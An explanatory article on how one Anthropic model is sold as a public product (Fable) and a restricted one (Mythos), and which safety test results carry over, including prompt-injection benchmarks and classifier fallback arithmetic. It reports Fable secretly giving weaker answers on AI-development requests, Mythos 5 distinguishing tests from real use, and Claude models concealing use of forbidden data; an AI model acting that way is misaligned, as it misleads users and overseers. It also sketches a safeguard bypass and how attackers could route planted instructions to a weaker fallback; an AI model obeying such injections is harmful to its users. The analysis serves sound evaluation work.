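# Public and restricted versions of the same AI model: which safety properties carry over

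## How can a public AI product and a restricted one be the same model?

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are two products that Anthropic builds on a single large language model. Anyone can use Fable, but only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which offers abilities in cybersecurity and biology that Fable's safeguards block. Anthropic first released the pair in June 2026 and has updated it twice since, most recently in November.

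Selling one model as two products complicates safety testing, because a developer may test one version and apply the result to both. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides an instruction in a web page or file, and an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) reads it and obeys it as if it came from the user. Anthropic ran such attacks on Mythos 5 and applied the results to Fable 5 "by extension", according to its *System Card* (2026), which reports safety and capability tests for the two models. In its launch post of June 9, 2026, Anthropic likewise reasoned that Fable 5's level of alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model is the same. How far that reasoning holds depends on what the two products have in common and on what stands between the model and the user in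 each.

### Weights, and what surrounds them

A language model predicts what text comes next. It converts the words of a request into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could follow. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers that this arithmetic multiplies by. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers questions, so a company can load the same weights onto many machines and sell access to them under any number of names.

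Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The result is a base model in the strict sense. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights again, using examples and feedback, until the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Anthropic uses this stage to train its models toward the values in Claude's "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave.

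Fable and Mythos share the same finished weights, including everything learned in post-training. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes them as sharing "the same base model", which is true but incomplete. Two products could start from one base model and then go through different post-training, so that one refuses what the other answers, or ignores hidden instructions that the other follows. Knowing only that they shared a base model would therefore tell a tester little about either.

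Anthropic has consistently described the public and restricted versions as the same model. In June it wrote of "the same underlying model weights", and its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models refers to "identical model weights". For the November release, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) refers to "the same underlying model". The weights are secret, so outsiders can't verify the claim, but Anthropic's published scores are consistent with it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents on scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which lists both scores, attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

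The products differ in their configuration, which is everything a company places around the underlying model. One part of the configuration is the system prompt, text that a service's operator puts before the user's message. In August, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, published a passage from one. The passage described how the US government had forced Fable and Mythos offline for part of June, and instructed Claude to confirm this if anyone asked. Those events came after Claude's training data ended, so the weights contained nothing about them, and without the passage the same weights would answer questions about them differently.

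System prompts can affect safety as well as knowledge. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in claude.ai, its consumer app, the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Developers who use a model through the API, which lets their own programs send it requests, write their own system prompts. So the app and the API can differ in safety even when both run a product of the same name.

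Classifiers are the other main part of the configuration, and they account for the biggest difference between Fable and Mythos. A classifier is a smaller, separate AI system that inspects a conversation and stops the main model from answering when it detects likely misuse. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cybersecurity classifiers should block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes, which could serve attack or defense. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which causes more false alarms.

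Some protections are in the model's weights. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and Mythos users encounter the effects of that training too. The company also reviews past traffic for patterns of misuse, and at the June launch it required 30 days of data retention for both products.

### Four releases in eight months

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had no public counterpart yet, to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing critical software. Anthropic said that month that it hoped to offer models with this level of ability to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. The partners found thousands of vulnerabilities in their own code, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expanding Mythos Access to 150 New Organizations*, and in June the company added about 150 more organizations to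 the program.

Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, less than three months after Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 went to the organizations that already had the preview, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

Anthropic planned a different configuration for a small number of biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. In its launch post, Anthropic calls this configuration Fable 5 with some safeguards off in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. The name "Mythos" has covered more than one configuration from the beginning, so two Mythos customers may find different requests blocked.

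Three days after the launch, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both products. The US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The order covered both products, although the bypass concerned the public version. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

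Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique in the Amazon report. The product people used in July had the same name as the one from early June but different safeguards, so test results for Fable need a date as well as a version number.

Version 5.1 was released on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was again open to all, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. According to the technology site tbreak, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1 at first. Anthropic was by then moving from a list of chosen partners to an application process. Its Life Sciences Verification Program already relaxed the biology safeguards for approved applicants, and its Cyber Verification Program was to do the same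 for the cybersecurity safeguards soon afterward.

Starting with version 5.2 on November 9, applicants could seek access to Mythos through either program. Fable 5.2 is available to subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and to developers through Anthropic's platform and the large cloud providers. Both products still have the same prices, now $8 and $40 per million tokens.

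The Mythos that Anthropic tests may also differ from the one it sells. Anthropic's explanation of its methods in the 5.1 system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, so that tests show what the model can do. The same document describes the product as having "more permissive" safeguards in certain domains. Both descriptions can be accurate if the first refers to the test setup and the second to what customers get. In that case, a score reported for "Mythos" may come from a configuration that no customer uses.

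### Findings without access to the model

A third product, Claude Security, uses the same weights but doesn't give its users direct access to the model. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs. It moved to Mythos 5 in August 2026, then to Mythos 5.1, and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use it without passing the vetting required for direct access to Mythos.

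Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Anthropic considers the risk greatest when a malicious user can steer a model directly. A customer of Claude Security picks a code repository and receives a list of findings, each with a standard category of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. The customer has no place to type a request for an exploit. If the customer wants help writing the fix, that work passes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which uses whatever models the organization already has, and a human must approve every patch.

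Fable limits which requests the model will answer, whereas Claude Security limits the form of both the request and the result. Limiting the form makes it much harder for customers to misuse the model, but it protects less against prompt injections in the inspected code, which an outsider may have written. The underlying model's resistance to prompt injection therefore matters here too, even though customers never give the model their own instructions.

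### What happens to a flagged request

Classifiers check every request to Fable 5.2, such as a request for code to exploit a flaw in an uploaded program. They check everything the model reads: the latest message, files, search results, stored memory and material from connected services. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers can block a request before the model starts answering or partway through its answer.

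In the Claude apps, the system then runs the same request on a fallback model from Anthropic's Opus line, which ranks below Fable in ability. Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The original request can set off the classifier again after switching back, because it is still part of the conversation, so the help page suggests editing that message. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

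According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, no other model answers by default when the API blocks a request. The developer can arrange for one by asking Anthropic's servers to retry on a recommended model, naming up to three substitutes, or writing code to resend the request. For a blocked request, the API returns a technically successful response rather than an error, with the stop reason "refusal". Another field usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity, biology or the development of competing AI models, and the response includes a sentence of explanation.

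Fallback makes it harder to tell which model wrote an answer. If the classifier fires midway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen, so a single reply can contain text from both models. If a developer has turned on server-side fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, without Fable running. Responses to these requests lack the usual handover marker, but they still include a field naming the model that answered. Anyone who tests Fable through the API has to check that field, or they may attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

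In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and the company considered performance in those sessions effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Each session may include many requests, so this figure does not give the share of individual requests that triggered a fallback. It is also an average over very different users. Anthropic warns people who do even routine security work to expect high fallback rates, and it does not recommend Fable for professional biology research.

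### Which topics trigger it, and which model answers

Anthropic has changed the topics and the substitutes since June. The table compares the rules for Fable 5 in its first weeks with the current rules on the help page, which apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Topic of the flagged request | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 since the release of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, above all offensive techniques | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
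| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers |
| Frontier AI development, such as systems for training large models | At first a silently weakened answer from Fable; then Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a rival) | Opus 4.8 answers | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a block and no fallback |

Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card that Fable would quietly give worse help when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers and developers were protesting within hours of the launch. They objected that a user could receive a deliberately poor answer and never find out. Anthropic apologized, and on June 11 it revised the system card. Flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wished the company had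 dropped the whole category. The change also matters for testing, because an evaluator can set aside answers labeled as coming from Opus but has no way to recognize answers that Fable has secretly weakened.

The requests that safeguards cover within a topic can change even when the topic's name stays the same. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, a task Anthropic classed as ambiguous when it described the Fable 5 classifiers. At launch, Fable 5 handed off most biology requests. Since an update in August, the safeguards target a large fraction of "dual-use" queries, which could serve both beneficial and harmful ends, in subjects such as virology, toxicology and drug design.

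Anthropic probably uses Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests, rather than the newer Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, because a weaker model is safer. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of two months earlier, scored 61.7%. Flagged requests sent to Opus 5.5 would therefore reach a model that scored higher than the restricted one on this test, with only its own safeguards to limit what it does. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but it agrees with Anthropic's statement that it sets safeguards for each model and topic according to the model's capability.

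### Degrees of sharing

"The same model" has several meanings in the AI industry, and which one applies determines how much one version's test results show about another.

| Degree of sharing | What the versions have in common | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Everything the model learned in pretraining and post-training | System prompt, classifiers, fallback, access rules | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
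| Same model trained further | A starting point and much of what it had learned | The weights, and often the safeguards too | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the rival developer OpenAI |
| Smaller model of the same brand | The developer and, in part, its methods | The weights altogether, and the level of ability | Claude Fable and Claude Haiku |

Brand names obscure the case in the bottom row most. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* lists Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as Anthropic's small, medium and large models below Fable. All of them are called Claude, and Anthropic trains them toward similar values, but each has its own weights.

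Fable 5.2 has more in common with Mythos 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, even though the names suggest otherwise. The two models in a release have identical weights, but behavior can get better or worse from one release to the next. For instance, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

Developers also keep versions that they never sell. One is the helpful-only variant, which they train without the usual refusals so they can measure what a model can do. It belongs near the middle row because it shares much of the finished model's training but not its final weights. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran many of its biological and chemical weapons tests on an earlier helpful-only version. It expected that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare the two directly.

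Fable fits two rows of the table. It runs on the same weights as Mythos unless its classifiers trigger and the system falls back to Opus, a different model. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scores close to Mythos 5 in areas where the classifiers do not trigger and close to Opus 4.8 where they do.

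## What must be true for a safety property to carry over?

Anthropic ran its June 2026 agent safety tests, which cover prompt injection and the malicious use of agents, only on Mythos 5 because it wanted to measure the model's own behavior. In a test of Fable 5, a classifier might block or reroute a request before the model could respond, so the score would mix the effects of the safeguards and the model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 "inherits the behaviors reported here", with the safeguards as an extra layer of protection.

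That is a good reason to test Mythos, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. The classifiers and fallback that would complicate a test of Fable also operate when the public uses it. If they can change a test score, they can also make outcomes for users better or worse.

### The inheritance argument

Spelled out, the inference from the restricted version to the public one has four premises:

1. The testers measured a property of the weights, and nothing else explains the result.
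2. The same weights answer the requests that public users send.
3. The system prompt, tools and settings in public use resemble those in the test.
4. Nothing that the company adds around the public model makes the property worse.

If all four are true, the public version should be about as safe as the restricted one, or safer, in whatever respect the testers measured. Any of them can be false even though the two products run identical weights.

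Testers mostly infer a model's dispositions from how it acts in staged situations, but a model may act differently when it recognizes the staging. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, faced this problem with Mythos 5. The model never sabotaged AI safety research in the institute's unprompted tests, but when asked to tell real usage data from synthetic reproductions, it did so with 84% accuracy. The institute therefore wrote that it could not be confident that good results in its tests reflected behavior in real use. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, that good behavior won't carry over to public users.

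The fallback to Opus is the clearest case of different weights answering. Anthropic took this into account in the June system card when it assessed whether Fable might undermine the work of governments or other AI companies, describing Fable's overall tendencies as generally "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". But the card's chapter on agent safety mentions the fallback only as added protection.

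A company can also run the right weights and still change the model's output. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description of the hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew in June. The safeguard's methods included modifying the user's prompt and applying steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that shift a model's internal calculations toward or away from some behavior. Under that safeguard, Fable and Mythos would have given different answers to the same question despite having identical weights.

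Settings can differ without anyone noticing. Gray Swan, a security company that runs attack tests on AI models, labeled some of its runs on Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The models were in fact thinking, because Anthropic had changed its API's default so that requests that left the setting out turned thinking on. Anthropic reported the error in the 5.1 system card in September. The setting can greatly affect safety results. When Opus 5 was tested operating a computer's screen without injection-specific safeguards, about twenty times as many attack attempts succeeded with thinking off as with it on.

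Safeguards added around a model usually help, but a safeguard against one danger can weaken the defense against another. Suppose a file contains a hidden instruction to run a hacking tool. The cybersecurity classifier flags the request, and an older, less capable model takes over. This reduces the risk of misuse, but the older model may be more likely to obey the hidden instruction, which makes the defense against prompt injection weaker. Anthropic found this pattern in coding tests of Fable 5.1 and wrote that it was working to improve "the interaction effects between the different classifiers".

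Outsiders can check some of these premises. The API identifies the model that answered each request, and developers know their own prompts and settings. But they can't tell from logs whether a model behaved well because the situation looked like a test.

### Weights, configuration and deployment

How much these failures matter depends on the property. Training gives a model its abilities (what it can do) and its dispositions (what it tends to do), and both are stored in the weights, so every copy of the weights has them, including a stolen one. Anthropic thinks that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The stolen model would keep its trained refusals until someone trained them away, but it would not come with Anthropic's classifiers.

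Some safety properties come from the configuration, which a company can change quickly. For example, the system prompt in Anthropic's consumer app directs people with eating disorders to a working helpline. Without that prompt, the same model may recommend one that has closed. A developer who builds a health app on Fable gets the model without that prompt. Anthropic noted in June that system prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from the models, and it called its Fable 5 results a snapshot from early June.

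Other safety properties come from the deployment, meaning who can use the product, what the company records and how it responds to problems. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that keeping 30 days of traffic would help it catch attacks spread across many requests. Grading a model's replies to test requests does not measure that protection.

Most of the safety properties that people care about draw on all three sources, as the table shows for four of them.

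| Property | What the weights contribute | What the configuration contributes | What the deployment contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | The ability itself | Classifiers that keep answers from users | Vetting of users, protection of the weights against theft |
| Refusals | Trained reluctance to help with harm | Rules in the system prompt, classifier blocks | Review of past traffic for misuse |
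| Resistance to prompt injection | A trained tendency to ignore instructions found in content | Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions, choice of answering model | Which private data and accounts the agent can reach |
| Honesty | A trained tendency to report truthfully | Wording of prompts, labels that show which model answered | People who check the agent's work |

Dangerous knowledge is the simplest case. Fable, the public version, has all the dangerous knowledge that Mythos has because they are the same model. Fable is safer only to the extent that the properties in the other two columns hold.

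The source of a refusal is harder to identify, because a user may not know whether the model declined or a classifier stopped it. Only the model's own refusals carry over with the weights.

Resistance to prompt injection depends on both training and filters. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect the results of an agent's searches and file reads before the model acts on them. In Claude Code, a second filter can block a dangerous action before it runs, so an attacker has to get past both. The deployment determines how much damage a successful attack does. An agent that can read private messages and send email is a much better target than one that can only read the weather forecast.

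Honesty depends mostly on a model's weights, but the weights determine how the model responds to each context, not a single disposition that holds in all of them. In tests on Anthropic's internal systems, the Claude models sometimes concealed that they had seen data they were told not to use, and they were less likely to admit using it when the question called this "cheating". The weights were the same under both wordings. A whole pattern of responses therefore carries over from Mythos to Fable, and the testers have sampled only part of it.

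The columns also overlap. The first stage of Fable's cybersecurity safeguard is a probe that reads the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers in its calculations. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a classifier. Anthropic has to train such a probe for a particular model. When it let the public attack similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, it acknowledged that the defense was not identical to Fable's because the probe was different.

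### The arithmetic of fallback

When a fallback model answers some of the requests, the public product's attack success rate is a weighted average:

success rate of the whole = (1 − f) × rate on requests the main model answers + f × rate on requests the fallback answers

Here f, the fallback share, is the fraction of requests that go to the fallback model. Each success rate is the fraction of attack attempts that succeed. As an invented example, suppose 0.5% of attempts succeed against the main model and 7% against the fallback.

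| Fallback share f | Successes through the main model | Successes through the fallback | Success rate of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.475% | 0.35% | about 0.8% |
| 50% | 0.25% | 3.5% | 3.75% |
| 95% | 0.025% | 6.65% | about 6.7% |

When the fallback answers 5% of requests, the product is still close to the main model in how easy it is to attack, but the fallback already accounts for about two fifths of the successful attacks. When the fallback answers 95%, the product is about as easy to attack as the fallback alone, and a tester who had measured only the main model would have underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 13.

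If the product blocks flagged requests without passing them on, as the API does by default, the fallback term disappears. With f at 95%, the success rate in the example falls to 0.025%, because flagged attacks get no answer. But legitimate users whose requests are flagged get no answer either. The same Fable model can therefore be far more or less resistant to attacks depending on one setting that the developer chooses.

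#### Who determines the fallback share

At launch, f averaged less than 5% of sessions, but it varies with what people ask. It was zero when the testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 fell back in more than half of a set of conversations designed to draw out misuse. On ExploitBench, a test in which the model attacks known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes.

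The share of runs in which Fable 5.1 fell back also varied widely in tests of prompt injection. It was 23% on one set of attacks from Gray Swan, with about half in coding tasks and under 10% in tasks that involved other tools or a computer's screen. On a different set of coding attacks, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. The launch average could therefore be badly misleading for programmers, who are among Fable's most likely users.

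These figures also count different things. ExploitBench episodes ran for an average of 27 turns before the safeguards flagged them, so Fable itself may have done much of the work in a flagged episode. The formula requires the share of requests or attempts.

Attackers may also have some control over f. Because Fable's classifiers also read web pages and files, someone who plants an instruction in a page could add text that triggers the classifiers, so that the weaker model handles the instruction. In the Claude apps, later requests in the conversation would be exposed too. And f changes when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic widened their safety margin for version 5.1, though the classifiers raised fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

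#### Why separate tests of each model aren't enough

Each rate in the formula applies only to the requests that reach that model. Because the classifiers don't select requests at random, testing each model on every attack and combining the results using f can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose testers launch the same 1,000 attacks at each model separately, and 5 succeed against the main model (0.5%) and 70 against the fallback (7%). In the public product, the classifiers send 100 of the attacks to the fallback, so f is 10%. With the two overall rates, the formula predicts that 1.15% of attacks will succeed. But attacks that resemble hacking may be the most likely both to trigger the classifiers and to work on the fallback. If the 100 attacks sent to the fallback include 40 of the 70 that work on it, and the other 900 include all 5 that work on the main model, then 45 attacks succeed against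 the product. The true rate is then 4.5%, almost four times the prediction. The sorting could also make the true rate lower than predicted. If the fallback resists all 100 attacks it receives, the rate is at most 0.5%.

Outside evaluators of Fable 5 had to decide which of these quantities to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a "pure" evaluation, which tries to exclude the influence of Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. A pure evaluation took extra work in Claude Code, which recorded model switches in a separate log rather than in the answer. It also can't substitute for a test of Mythos, because an evaluator who discards the flagged tasks measures Fable only on the rest, which may be easier or harder than the full set.

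The formula is also limited because it averages over single attempts, while testers often report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In Anthropic's coding tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker got 200 attempts per scenario. If those attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success on each would succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios. With the example's chance of roughly 0.8% at a 5% fallback share, that would rise to 81%. The actual figures are lower because successes cluster in the scenarios where a model is weakest, but a small difference per attempt can still matter a great deal when an attacker can try many times.

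### Is safety a property of models at all?

Some researchers would object to the inheritance argument regardless of this arithmetic. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. The essay appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology.

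Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The harm is in the linked page, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. The model would have to refuse to write emails to guarantee that it never helps a phisher. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming email. They also think it is much easier to identify misuse afterward, from the hundreds of queries an account may have sent, than to judge each query as it arrives.

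Anthropic's division of one model into two products would make no sense if safety from misuse were in the weights. A request for a working exploit can read the same whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal, and training can't tell the model which one is asking. So Anthropic vets people, and judges the same weights fit for vetted defenders to use without the cybersecurity classifiers but unfit for the public to use that way.

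Safety engineers reached a similar position long before language models. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, argues that safety comes from how a system's parts interact, and that an accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a well-known example. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where its good record had depended on that rocket's flight path. The Ariane 5 flew a different path with a higher horizontal speed, so a number in the software grew too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

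*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes the same difference in approach. Traditional engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns "upstream" questions that don't depend on the application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb.

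Limiting what a system can output is one way to make it safer without changing the model. Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines a system that can only answer "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" about a picture. The engineer has left the model no way to do anything else, however intelligent it is. Claude Security applies the same idea less strictly by returning a fixed form of report and taking no free-form requests.

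Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong for misuse, but they limit its scope. They write that it applies "less strongly" to failures such as prompt injection. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model that refuses to produce those is safer in every setting.

Their reasoning also suggests why prompt injection is different. A model can't see the page behind a phishing link, but an agent under a prompt injection attack can usually see both the user's request and the planted instruction. That gives it most of the information it needs to tell them apart, and a developer can train it to do so. Some cases remain ambiguous, since a user may really want an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide, but the model is missing much less information than it is with a phishing email.

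In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either across the board. O'Keefe's point is about where to intervene, but the best reply for the inheritance argument is that some dispositions carry over with the weights. Anthropic's tests of harmful requests support this reply, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave harmless answers at nearly the same rate without a system prompt.

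Leveson's view allows for this, because engineers routinely test components. A manufacturer can measure a brake pad's grip in a laboratory, and the pad will grip equally well in every car at the temperatures tested. Whether the car stops in time also depends on its weight, tires and driver. Resistance to prompt injection is similar. Fable has the same resistance as Mythos on requests it answers itself, when the prompts and tools are like those in the tests. If a request goes to Opus, the user gets Opus's resistance instead.

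## Did Fable 5 inherit Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection?

Anthropic made its most specific claim of inheritance in the June 2026 system card. It called the Mythos models its most resilient yet against prompt injection and reasoned that because Fable 5 has the same core model, "it inherits these gains, making it our most robust generally-available model." By this claim, Fable 5 resists prompt injection better than Anthropic's other public models, including Opus 4.8.

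The card reports no prompt injection results for Fable 5. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 instead, to measure the model's own resistance without the effect of Fable's safeguards, and compared it mainly with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. The table shows the results for these three models with thinking on and no filters against injection.

| Test | Size | What the figure measures | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
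|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 19 scenarios | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 4.8% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.45% | 0.0% | 7.03% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Share of attempts that succeed | 0.82% | 0.43% | 7.14% |
| Browser use | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Share of attempts that succeed | 29.7% | 5.9% | 31.5% |

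Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about a sixteenth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding, and about a ninth as often in computer use. In the browser, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on both models. Mythos Preview resisted attacks better than Mythos 5 in everything except tool use. Anthropic's executive summary is more modest than the claim about Fable, describing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as performing "broadly comparably to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview" under attack.

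### Attacks that testers replay

The tool-use test is Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, which grew out of a public competition in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks hidden in data that the agent would read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks for the benchmark. For the Mythos 5 test, it used hidden attacks that had worked against several models.

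Testers replay these attacks unchanged against each new model. This makes models easy to compare, but the attacks become outdated, and a model may resist every known attack and still obey a new one. Anthropic warned that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security", citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Other researchers cite the same paper as evidence that newer attacks easily get past defenses whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

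By June 2026, ART had become a poor test for comparing these models. A single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success against each of the three, so clear differences appeared only after many attempts. Rounding partly explains why the single-attempt rates look identical. Rates of 0.05% and 0.1% both round to 0.1%, but if attempts were independent, they would grow to 4.9% and 9.5% after 100 attempts, close to the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 respectively. Mythos 5's lead of 1.3 percentage points over Mythos Preview is much less reliable, because the scores are averaged over 19 scenarios and a difference of about 25 points in one scenario would be enough to produce it.

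Anthropic called 4.8% the strongest result it had observed on ART with thinking on. But in the Opus 4.8 system card, it had already reported the same figure for that model's predecessor, Opus 4.7, with thinking off. It also wrote there that its latest models had largely saturated the benchmark, which made the measurements noisy.

By late July, Anthropic had replaced ART with another set of fixed attacks, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which builds on a more recent Gray Swan competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models in that competition. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its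 final answer.

The new benchmark has 28 fresh scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work against many models. In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic put the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 2.6% for Mythos 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are better evidence than the ART result for the claim that Mythos 5 resists known attacks more reliably than Opus 4.8.

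### Attackers that learn

For the coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts its approach to how models respond. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human experts. The standard version found no successful coding attacks against Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger one against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models, then used it to test the newer ones. The 7.03% for Opus 4.8 comes from this stronger version, so the standard version had failed partly because it was too weak.

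The browser test has a similar history. Anthropic introduced an early version with Opus 4.5, when 8.0% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded without safeguards. The rate on that test later fell close to zero with Opus 4.8. Anthropic then hired professional attackers to develop new attacks in more complex web environments, and the rate for the same Opus 4.8 model rose to 31.5%.

None of these attackers had trained on Mythos 5. Shade had trained on older models. The professionals had adapted their browser attacks to Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused those attacks unchanged on Mythos 5. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic cautioned that such transferred attacks may miss weaknesses specific to a newer model. The same caution applies to Mythos 5, so someone who studied Mythos 5 itself might do better than these scores suggest. Anthropic had also held a one-week contest in which people attacked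 Opus 4.8 directly, but it reported no such contest for Mythos 5 in June.

Transferred attacks can also distort comparisons, because a model usually looks worse against an attacker that trained on it. Anthropic notes this about Sonnet 4.6 in the coding test. The same effect can make other developers' models look better by comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results from Gray Swan's attacks on one such model, advises caution in comparing models because the attacker had trained against Claude.

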